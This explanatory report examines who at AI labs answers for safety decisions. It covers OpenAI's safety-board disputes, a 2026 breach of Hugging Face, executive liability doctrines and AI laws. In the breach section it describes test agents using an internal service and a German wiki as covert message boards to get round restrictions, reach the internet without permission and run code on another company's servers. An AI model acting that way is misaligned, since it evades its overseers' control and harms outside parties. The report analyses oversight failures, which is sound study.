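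OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. If that account is right, the directors believed for a time that the safety board had approved two enhancements that it had not.

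Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a separate episode in a video deposition shown to jurors in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. A lawyer asked whether she understood that to be true, and she answered "No", according to TechYes. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. She sent the model to the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory.

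Murati knows first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not what the lawyers had told Altman. Altman could have misunderstood them. She also described her criticism of him as "completely management related", and said she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her work.

In responding to Toner, OpenAI has focused on why the directors briefly removed Altman in November 2023. When she repeated her criticisms the following year, the company told Fortune (2024) that an independent review had found the decision to remove him was not based on concerns about product safety or security. That finding concerns the directors' motives, so it could be correct even if Altman misreported the approvals.

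A third disagreement concerns Microsoft's tests on Bing users in India in 2022. Madhyamam Online, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft used GPT-4 in these tests without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. In 2024 a Microsoft spokesman told the New York Times that the tests had not used OpenAI's models, but the company later confirmed that a small test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed it beforehand.

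According to the same summary, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting, and Altman hadn't mentioned it. Whether his silence deserves criticism depends on when he found out.

The Indian test exposed a weakness in the joint board's authority, which worked only if both companies brought their models to it. The disputes over what Altman said arose because directors and executives were relying on spoken reports of what other people had decided. A dated list of the safety board's approvals, sent directly to the directors, would have quickly settled the argument about the three enhancements. Toner testified that she was used to the directors "not being very informed about things", as Lopatto reported from the trial, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash"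 over time. Even careful reviewers would have needed a way to tell the directors what they had approved.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

The delay at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 involved more people and, judging by the public evidence, less dispute about what anyone said. AI agents in the company's tests had used a shared internal service as a message board to exchange information that helped them get round restrictions. Different employees saw parts of this at different times. The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

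| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who later needed it |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Agents were using the board to move through the network | Decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Leaders of the incident response | The service had failed, but not that the message board existed or why it mattered | Had the service repaired, after which tests resumed |
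| 19–20 July | Security investigators | The agents' activity was connected to the break-in at Hugging Face | Began stopping tests and notified Hugging Face |

The on-call staff made the clearest decision. They knew about the message board, considered stopping the test and let it continue. Two weeks later, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. The decision may have been reasonable given what they knew that night, and an investigator would want to ask whether anyone had told them about the sightings in May. The leaders who responded on 5 July had more authority but apparently less information. They didn't know the message board existed, although on-call staff had traced suspicious activity to it eight days earlier.

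So far this looks like the ordinary effect of size and specialisation. A research team, an on-call rota and a security group can hold different pieces of the same problem without anyone hiding anything. OpenAI's wording is slightly inconsistent about how serious the failure was. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI concedes that somebody ought to have acted, but does not identify who that was.

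A warning to senior executives is harder to explain by specialisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which carries New York Times reporting, describes emails from two employees to top executives, sent months before the breach, raising concerns that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. If the report is accurate, this was an override, because people with power over the schedule were warned and chose to go ahead.

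The emails were about monitoring in general, so they don't show that executives knew about the message board. They are still relevant, because OpenAI says its monitors weren't running on the tests involved, and that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

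In a related incident, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't quite answer the accusation about executives. In its statement, the company did not say when it had learned of the wiki activity.

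Outside reviewers couldn't determine who knew what in May. Nolan reports that OpenAI limited the independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach to roughly the week around it and gave the investigators only a few days on site. The May sightings and the 27 June decision fell outside the period investigated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's own report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, which readers would need to judge the on-call decision.

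Public discussion has focused on the agents. In its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no human directed the individual steps. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that describing the breach this way shifts blame from the people who built and ran the system to the model. Their objection is fair for phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which refers to the shared service. But they also quote the panel's statement that the agents' behaviour followed from deliberate corporate choices about training, access and controls, so the panel didn't ignore the company's part. The agents may well have been misaligned, but people decided to run them without monitors and to keep the test going on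 27 June.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. These rules should help the next on-call engineer who sees something strange, but they would help less if an employee had already warned the company's leaders and been told to hurry.

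## When can the law hold an individual executive responsible?

Overriding a safety warning is usually not a crime. To convict an executive, a prosecutor must identify an offence that covers what happened and prove that the executive's own conduct and state of mind meet its requirements. A claim for damages needs less proof, but the executive must still have broken a duty of their own. The company is a separate defendant under separate rules, and is normally easier to hold liable.

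### How a company becomes guilty

A company acts only through people, so courts need a rule for deciding whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. American federal courts have used a rule called vicarious liability since 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates. Under this rule, an employee's crime is also the company's if the employee was doing their job and meant, at least partly, to benefit the company. The rule applies to everyone from junior clerks to chief executives, even if they were breaking company policy.

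The collective knowledge doctrine goes further by adding together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England*, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash 31 times by handing over several smaller cheques at once. The bank was required to report each withdrawal but reported none. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and colleagues knew the other parts, the bank knew all of it. An appeals court upheld that instruction in 1987. The doctrine is less useful for proving intent. The prosecution still had to show that the bank broke the rule wilfully, and several later courts have refused to find a guilty intent by combining what innocent employees knew.

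Petrin (2026) thinks, in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, that rules of this kind suit AI better than rules that start from one person's wrongdoing, because a harmful output may not trace back to any single human mistake. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, for example, pooling employees' knowledge would mean treating OpenAI as knowing, by 5 July, everything one team had seen in May and on-call staff had seen in June. That is more than any one person there seems to have known. But a prosecutor relying on pooled knowledge could charge only OpenAI, and only if the facts amounted to an offence.

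English law used to treat far fewer people's acts as the company's own. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheap packets and charged a customer the full price. The House of Lords cleared Tesco because the shop's manager, who had failed to check the shelves, was too junior to be the company's "directing mind". In law he was another person, whose mistake Tesco could blame. The rule favoured large companies because their directors rarely handle the details that go wrong.

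Parliament has since widened the test twice. As HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company liable for economic crimes that a senior manager commits, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended this to all offences. The extension took effect on 29 June 2026. According to Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them. The company is liable only if the manager acted within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A good compliance system is no defence, although DAC Beachcroft expects documented oversight to matter when prosecutors decide whether to bring a case.

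All of these rules make the company guilty, and a manager can be convicted only on a separate charge. To convict the company, an English prosecutor now has to prove that a senior manager committed the offence, but doesn't have to put that manager on trial. Someone who approves releases at a frontier lab is almost certainly a senior manager, so in England a decision record could help convict the lab as well as the person who signed it.

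### Personal participation

The invented release, in which a model shipped after its cyber safeguard had failed the lab's own test, can also show what a record changes. Suppose criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network and a patient dies while the systems are down. In one version, nobody recorded who approved the launch. In the other, the chief executive signed a page the day before the launch. The page records the test result, the safety committee's recommendation to wait a week, and the reasons for overriding the committee: the sample was small and a rival was about to launch. It also requires staff to double their monitoring for hacking during the first month.

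An executive can be held responsible for committing a crime, ordering one or helping with it, even when acting on the company's behalf. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, most offences require a wrongful act by someone who knew the facts that made it criminal. Much of the proof comes from emails, approvals and colleagues' testimony. At Backpage, a website that published prostitution advertisements, the chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. Three other officers were convicted at trial.

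It is harder to hold an executive responsible when a stranger misuses the product. To be guilty of helping with someone else's crime, a person generally must want it to succeed, and knowing about it isn't enough. Backpage's staff had edited advertisements to disguise what was being sold and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Federal prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. But FedEx had only carried parcels and had treated the pharmacies like its other customers, and the prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without saying why. Just Security compares the two cases and suggests that judges and juries look at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals and whether the company built its business around them. A general-purpose model whose filter misses some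 harmful requests looks far more like FedEx than Backpage.

If someone dies, the more plausible charge is one based on recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the defect but preferred to save money. The jury acquitted Ford, and no executive was on trial. But a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored advice to muzzle and train them, and in about 30 earlier incidents they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. The state's Supreme Court held that the murder charge required awareness that her conduct endangered someone's life.

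A reckless homicide case against the invented chief executive would probably fail at the start without a record of the decision, because nobody could prove who approved the launch. A single page would prove that the executive approved it and knew the risk. The same page also contains the defence that the sample was small and the extra monitoring sensible. A jury might accept this, or might decide that a rival's launch is a poor reason to ignore a safety limit. The prosecution would still have to prove that the release caused the death, even though the criminals chose the target and might have managed the attack with another model.

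The patient's family could sue for negligence instead, and would only need to show that their account was more likely true than not. To win against the chief executive as well as the lab, they would have to prove that the chief executive was personally involved in the careless decision, which the record establishes. Most families would probably still focus on the lab, because it has more money.

Blame can also fall on someone more junior. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the backup driver, who investigators had found was distracted by a streaming device. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn in *Operational Agency* that when an autonomous system does harm, liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. In the invented example of a release without a record, the evaluation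 lead may be the person most clearly named on paper, because she reported the results.

### Wilful blindness

Executives who arrange not to know something can lose the defence of ignorance. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a "high probability" that a fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness and carelessness aren't enough. The case was civil, but the Court took the idea from criminal law, where prosecutors use it.

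Useful evidence would include an instruction to keep a result out of writing, or an executive's habit of leaving the room whenever a certain test came up. The executive could argue in defence that they honestly believed nothing was wrong, or had an innocent reason for not asking. This defence is often believable at a large company, where nobody could check everything.

Suppose that in the undocumented release, the chief executive heard about "a problem with the cyber tests" and told the head of product to keep it off the agenda. That would resemble the fryer case if the head of product were willing to testify. If the chief executive saw only a summary that described the safeguards as "broadly on track", the theory would fail because the chief executive neither suspected a problem nor avoided learning about one. With the signed record, prosecutors wouldn't need the theory, because the chief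 executive plainly knew.

Wilful blindness can replace only proof of knowledge, so it can't show that an executive wanted hackers to succeed. It also has to concern the specific fact the executive must have known. The emails in which OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring would help to show that those executives knew the monitoring was poor, but not that they believed the company's agents were probably breaking into another company.

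### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

For a small group of American offences, an executive's ignorance isn't a defence. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that repackaged drugs under its own label and shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. The jury convicted him but couldn't agree on a verdict for the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although he had no personal part in the shipments.

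*United States v. Park* (1975) applied the same idea to a much larger business. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and again some months later. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. Prosecutors answered that he already knew about similar trouble in Philadelphia, which should have warned him that the arrangement wasn't working. The jury convicted him and the judge fined him $250.

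After *Park*, the prosecution has to prove that a violation occurred, that the officer's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that they failed to do so. By-laws, job descriptions and organisation charts are therefore good evidence of what the officer's position involved. The main defence is that the officer was powerless to prevent the violation. Having delegated the job doesn't help the officer much if they could have taken it back.

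The penalty can include prison. Austin and Peter DeCoster ran an Iowa egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have made 56,000 people ill. They pleaded guilty as responsible officers and were each sentenced to three months in prison. They argued on appeal that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people for an offence they didn't know about. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a divided appeals court upheld the sentences, reasoning that the DeCosters were being punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak rather than for their employees' conduct.

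This doctrine would defeat many of the ways companies obscure who is responsible for a decision, because an executive who delegates a task or reads only the summary still has the power to intervene. But it only identifies who is guilty of an existing offence. American food law provides such an offence by making it a crime to ship contaminated food, even if nobody knew about the contamination. No general American statute makes it a crime to release an unsafe AI model. The federal hacking law requires intentional access, so it would apply to the criminals but not to the chief executive. California can penalise a large lab for breaking its own published safety framework, but that penalty is civil and falls on the company.

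So the chief executive in the invented release would not be liable under this route, with or without a record. If Congress created such an offence, the record would matter less here than elsewhere, since an organisation chart would be enough to show the chief executive's authority. The record might matter more to the evaluation lead, who could use it to prove that she reported the problem and had no power to stop the launch.

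Similarly, many British regulatory statutes make a director guilty if the company commits an offence with the director's consent or connivance or, in some statutes, through the director's neglect. These provisions also apply only if the company itself has committed an offence.

### Oversight duties

Directors and officers also owe duties to the company. OpenAI's main companies are registered in Delaware, where the leading case on directors' duty of oversight is *Caremark* (1996). It arose after a healthcare company paid heavily to settle allegations of illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that brings serious problems to their attention. Under this and later decisions, shareholders can win by proving that directors never tried to set up such a system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Both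 require bad faith, so a board that tried but did it poorly is not liable under this rule.

Delaware's courts applied this strictly for two decades, and most claims failed early. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Managers had received alarming test results, but the minutes contained no sign that directors had heard about them. In the *McDonald's* litigation of 2023, the plaintiffs alleged that the head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. A Delaware judge held that officers owe the same kind of duty as directors within their own area and must pass serious warnings upwards. This reasoning could apply to a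 head of safety at an AI lab who kept quiet about a failed test.

Directors can defend themselves by showing that they responded to a problem, even weakly. A judge dismissed the claims against the *McDonald's* directors on this basis. Directors can also argue that the company took a bad business risk but broke no law. Hackers had used SolarWinds' software to get into its customers' systems, but a court dismissed the shareholders' suit against the company's directors in 2022, partly because poor cybersecurity isn't in itself illegal. The directors of a lab that ignores its own test limit could make the same argument, except where a law such as California's requires the lab to follow its framework.

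Petrin adds a problem specific to AI. Delaware directors must inform themselves of all important information reasonably available before making a decision. The law lets them rely in good faith on certain experts, but AI tools are not among them, so directors who approved a launch after reading only a chatbot's summary of the test results might lack protection. Petrin also cites *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 Australian judgment in which the court said directors can't use having too much to read as an excuse. The court accepted that AI might help them understand board papers, provided they still used their own judgement.

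In the hypothetical release, shareholders would first ask for the board's minutes. If the minutes don't mention safety tests, and the board had no routine for hearing about overrides, the lab is in a similar position to Blue Bell, and the missing record counts against the directors. If the signed page went to the board, the directors can show that the reporting system worked. But any director who read the page and said nothing would have to explain why, and the page would be evidence of what that director knew. The chief executive would probably avoid liability on these facts, because one debatable override falls well short of bad faith.

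A successful suit wouldn't compensate the patient's family. Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which US federal prosecutors deferred or dropped a case against a company, usually in return for a payment and promises of reform. Prosecutors charged individuals in connection with 104 of these agreements, or 34 per cent. They charged 414 people in total, most of them middle managers rather than senior officers.

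In the other 66 per cent of cases, the government charged no individuals, even though it thought it had enough against the company to extract a settlement. This doesn't show that guilty executives escaped, because in some cases the evidence may have been scattered among so many employees that no one person had committed a provable crime. Garrett's count also stops just before the Justice Department announced in 2015 that companies wanting credit for cooperation would have to identify the individuals involved. Later administrations loosened that policy and then restored it.

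A company's settlement may not help prosecutors convict individuals. In 2017 a Tesco subsidiary agreed to pay a £129 million penalty over false accounting. Prosecutors then tried three former executives, and all three were acquitted. In a 1971 case, by contrast, Tesco itself avoided conviction by blaming a manager.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

A criminal investigation in Florida could test how far these doctrines apply to an AI company. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. According to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026), the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest and how many victims it would take to attract media attention. A year later James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and said that ChatGPT would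 face murder charges if it were a person. His theory, set out in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), is that Florida treats anyone who aids or counsels a crime as equally guilty of it.

ChatGPT isn't a person, so prosecutors need to prove that someone at OpenAI had a guilty state of mind. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, think it might be enough that the developer knew criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. They point to a civil case in New Mexico, where a jury found Meta liable after hearing that the company had been repeatedly warned about harm to children and had kept the design choices that caused it. According to Just Security, knowledge and indifference are generally not enough to make someone guilty of aiding a crime. Florida's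 standard jury instructions support that stricter view, since they require a conscious intent that the crime take place. Evidence like that in the New Mexico case might therefore support a claim for damages without proving that anyone at OpenAI aided a murder.

The state's subpoena asked for OpenAI's policies on threats of violence and on cooperation with the police. It also asked for charts of the company's executives and senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. The charts would show who held which job, but a prosecutor would still have to connect one of those people to a decision about how ChatGPT handles such conversations.

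Uthmeier also filed a civil suit on 1 June against OpenAI and Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) seeks to make Altman personally liable, and alleges that he directed ChatGPT's safety policies and personally chose which features went into production. If true, that would be strong evidence of participation. But the state pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", so it doesn't claim first-hand knowledge of Altman's decisions. Records of who approved each feature could confirm or refute the allegation.

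OpenAI is fighting the civil suit and maintains that its safeguards are sufficient. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month Uthmeier asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Wheatley, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*, 2026).

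The criminal investigation was still open in September, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, and Uthmeier had announced no charges against OpenAI or its executives. He told reporters that his office was examining how involved executives were and what they knew. He also called for a new law imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Without a special session, legislators can't consider it before March 2027, and the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would prevent Florida from applying it to the 2025 shooting.

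### A new corporate offence, or less personal fault?

Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in criminal law. A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed several offences, but an AI system has no guilty mind for a court to attribute to the company. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, would fill the gap by treating a company's AI as one of its employees. Slabe objects that a court could then convict a company without considering how good its safeguards were, and that prosecutors would need to prove a pattern of harmful conduct to establish intent.

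Slabe proposes an offence modelled on England's crime of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe prefers this to strict liability because convicting careful labs along with careless ones would make a conviction mean less and could discourage useful work.

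The offence would apply only to companies, so executives would face no charge themselves, though Slabe expects a conviction to affect their careers and reputations. The omission is notable because Slabe, as a policy adviser in Australia, led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws that exposed company officers to up to 25 years in prison.

Petrin sees less need for a new offence, because courts can usually trace harm to a company's failures in design, testing, warning or supervision. He thinks real gaps are rare and arise when everyone took reasonable care and something unforeseeable happened anyway, or when the offence requires an intent or knowledge that nobody had. In the long term, he expects AI to push the law towards liability centred on the company, where managers' personal fault matters little.

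Slabe and Petrin agree that the company should answer for the quality of its systems as a whole. They disagree mainly about whether existing law is enough. Slabe wants a criminal conviction because damages move money without condemning what the company did. Petrin has the better argument about compensation, since a lab can pay far more than an executive can and victims shouldn't have to find a guilty individual first. His argument is weaker for overrides, because releasing a model after a failed test is an ordinary human choice, even if it may be impossible to explain why the model gave a hacker a particular answer. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts infer such choices from the system itself, for instance by treating its safety features as evidence of how much care its makers took. That could show that a filter was inadequate, but not who knew this and shipped the model anyway.

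The invented lab would stand trial under Slabe's offence for the hospital break-in if the model had given the criminals enough help. If the lab had no record, it would have to prove that it took reasonable care over a decision it couldn't show anyone had made. With the signed page, the two sides would argue about whether doubling the monitoring was an adequate substitute for waiting a week. The chief executive would probably be the most important witness, but could not be a defendant.

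## What do AI laws and pledges require of named people?

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, requires a lab to say which executive approved a model. The laws put duties on the company and penalise it for breaking them. The European Union's code of practice goes a little further and calls for companies to divide responsibility among senior posts. China can fine individual managers, though mainly under laws about networks and data. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is the closest an American legislature has come to requiring an executive's signature.

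| Instrument | Must the company name someone? | Must that person sign? | Must it record and keep the decision? | Who faces the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | No | No | No, but it must keep for five years whatever it redacts from published documents | The company |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Three contacts for official enquiries | No | No, but the same five-year rule applies | The company |
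| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Contacts | Not according to lawyers' summaries | Audit results only | The company |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Senior posts, not names | No | Yes, it must describe how it decided | The company, under the EU's AI Act |
| China's algorithm, network and data rules | Yes | Not for each release | No | The company and "directly responsible" staff |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Executives signed the accord itself | No | Nobody |
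| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Senior personnel | Yes, every year | Safety protocol and test results | The company, and in early drafts a signatory who lied |

### California, New York and Illinois

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's law puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review their risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. With each new model, they must also summarise those assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. They can do all this without saying who weighed the results or whether anyone disagreed.

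The record-keeping rule covers only information that a company cuts from a published document, which the company must keep for five years. If a lab never writes down who approved a release, it has no record of the approver to keep.

SB 53 can make a voluntary promise enforceable, because California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A lab whose framework required a named officer to sign each release would risk a penalty for skipping the signature, while a promise that an "appropriate" governance body will decide is much harder to break.

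The law's whistleblower rules may do more to establish what individual executives knew. Large developers must give staff who handle the most serious risks a way to report dangers internally and anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. An executive who received such a report would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the danger. The OpenAI employees who were concerned about poor monitoring reportedly emailed executives, but a report through this channel should have reached the board as well.

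New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows California's law closely, but it does require names. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement listing three contacts before it can operate a frontier model in the state. But the main contact's job is "receiving inquiries" from officials, which a junior lawyer could do without knowing anything about a release. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* shows that the regulator will not publish the contacts. The regulator can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or to correct a false one.

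The disclosure statement must contain all the information that the new office in charge of the act requires, so the office might be able to add a question about who approves releases. A company might well object that the legislature never intended the form to collect more than contact details. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. That is fair to a company whose customer misused a model, but a company could presumably use the same argument to blame one of its own employees.

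Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *AI: The Washington Report* (Hecht, Barron and Teo, 2026) lists primary contacts among the details a developer must file, but does not list an executive's signature.

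The audit could still produce better records of decisions. An auditor who checks whether a lab followed its framework needs evidence that the right person approved a release. Most obviously, this would be a written approval if the framework gives that power to the chief executive, though the minutes of a meeting might be enough if it gives the power to a "leadership team". LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the bill sets rules for keeping and publishing audit results, so there should be a lasting record of at least the auditor's conclusion.

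### How California dropped the signature

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter predecessor of SB 53. The two bills differed partly in how they treated senior staff.

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Early drafts required developers of the largest models to certify their compliance to a new state agency each year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certificate under penalty of perjury, a felony that carries up to four years in prison in the state. Developers also had to designate senior personnel to make sure employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol.

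The perjury clause caused more alarm than its wording justified. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse a model. Wiener replied in a public letter that this was false. Perjury means stating something you know to be untrue, so an officer who signed honestly and turned out to be wrong would have committed no crime. The critics had a better point about uncertainty, because the officer would have been certifying compliance with new safety standards that no court had interpreted. Most people would want extensive legal advice before signing that.

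In August 2024 an Assembly committee removed the perjury clause, leaving only civil penalties, and dropped the proposed agency. The version that the legislature passed still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, now addressed to the attorney general. The company had to describe how that officer had verified compliance, including which materials the officer had reviewed. After an accident, investigators could have used this description to find out what a particular executive had read. But the statement was about compliance with the law in general, so it wouldn't necessarily have explained why the company released a given model.

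Most of the bill's larger opponents had other complaints. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier safety, Meta and Google also opposed the bill, and Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress feared it would hurt the state's AI industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost while ignoring smaller models used in risky settings. He did not mention the signature requirement. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no such requirement and became law exactly a year later.

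New York's law lost similar provisions. The first version, published by the New York State Senate, required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel" responsible for compliance, and required an outside auditor to assess whether the company had given them real power. The developer also had to keep detailed test results for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The final act contains none of these requirements. It also sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. The first version allowed 5 per cent of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models, which would be $50 million for a company that had spent $1 billion on computing.

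Legislators in both states had draft wording for a responsible senior person but passed laws without it. That doesn't prove they rejected the idea on its merits. In California, the signature requirement was part of a much larger bill that failed for other reasons. New York's final text mostly copies California's, perhaps to spare companies from following two different sets of rules.

### The European code

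The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter that includes a commitment on allocating responsibility. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A large company meets the commitment if it assigns four jobs as follows. A board committee or similar independent body oversees risk management. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for managing the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks that the arrangement works and reports to the board.

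In the invented release, the head of product argued for launching on time and had no formal responsibility for the result. Under the code, the head of product would probably have been responsible for managing the cyber risk, and a second executive with no product to launch would have been watching. The code doesn't specify which of them would have the final say, and companies need to give only the executives' posts, not their names.

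The code requires more documentation than any of the American laws. For each model, a signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risks and describes how the company decided to go ahead. The company must also keep track of its key decisions about risk and retain technical documentation for at least ten years after release. That comes close to a decision record, but a company could describe the procedure without identifying anyone who took part. The public has no right to see the full report.

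Departing from the code isn't an offence in itself, because companies can choose other ways to comply with the EU's AI Act. If a company breaches the act, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power in August 2026, but can't use it to fine a lab's executives.

### China's personal fines

China requires companies to name responsible people and can penalise individuals. Companies whose algorithms could influence public opinion must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China and name a person responsible for algorithm security on the registration form. The Cybersecurity Law also requires companies that run networks to appoint someone responsible for cybersecurity.

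China's 2023 rules on generative AI rely largely on the penalties in older laws. One is the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has allowed fines of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) on managers and other staff who are "directly responsible" for the most serious breaches. Another is the Personal Information Protection Law, under which regulators can also ban a responsible person from senior posts for a time.

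Regulators have used these powers against top executives. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data and network security laws. They also fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each, and publicly found both responsible.

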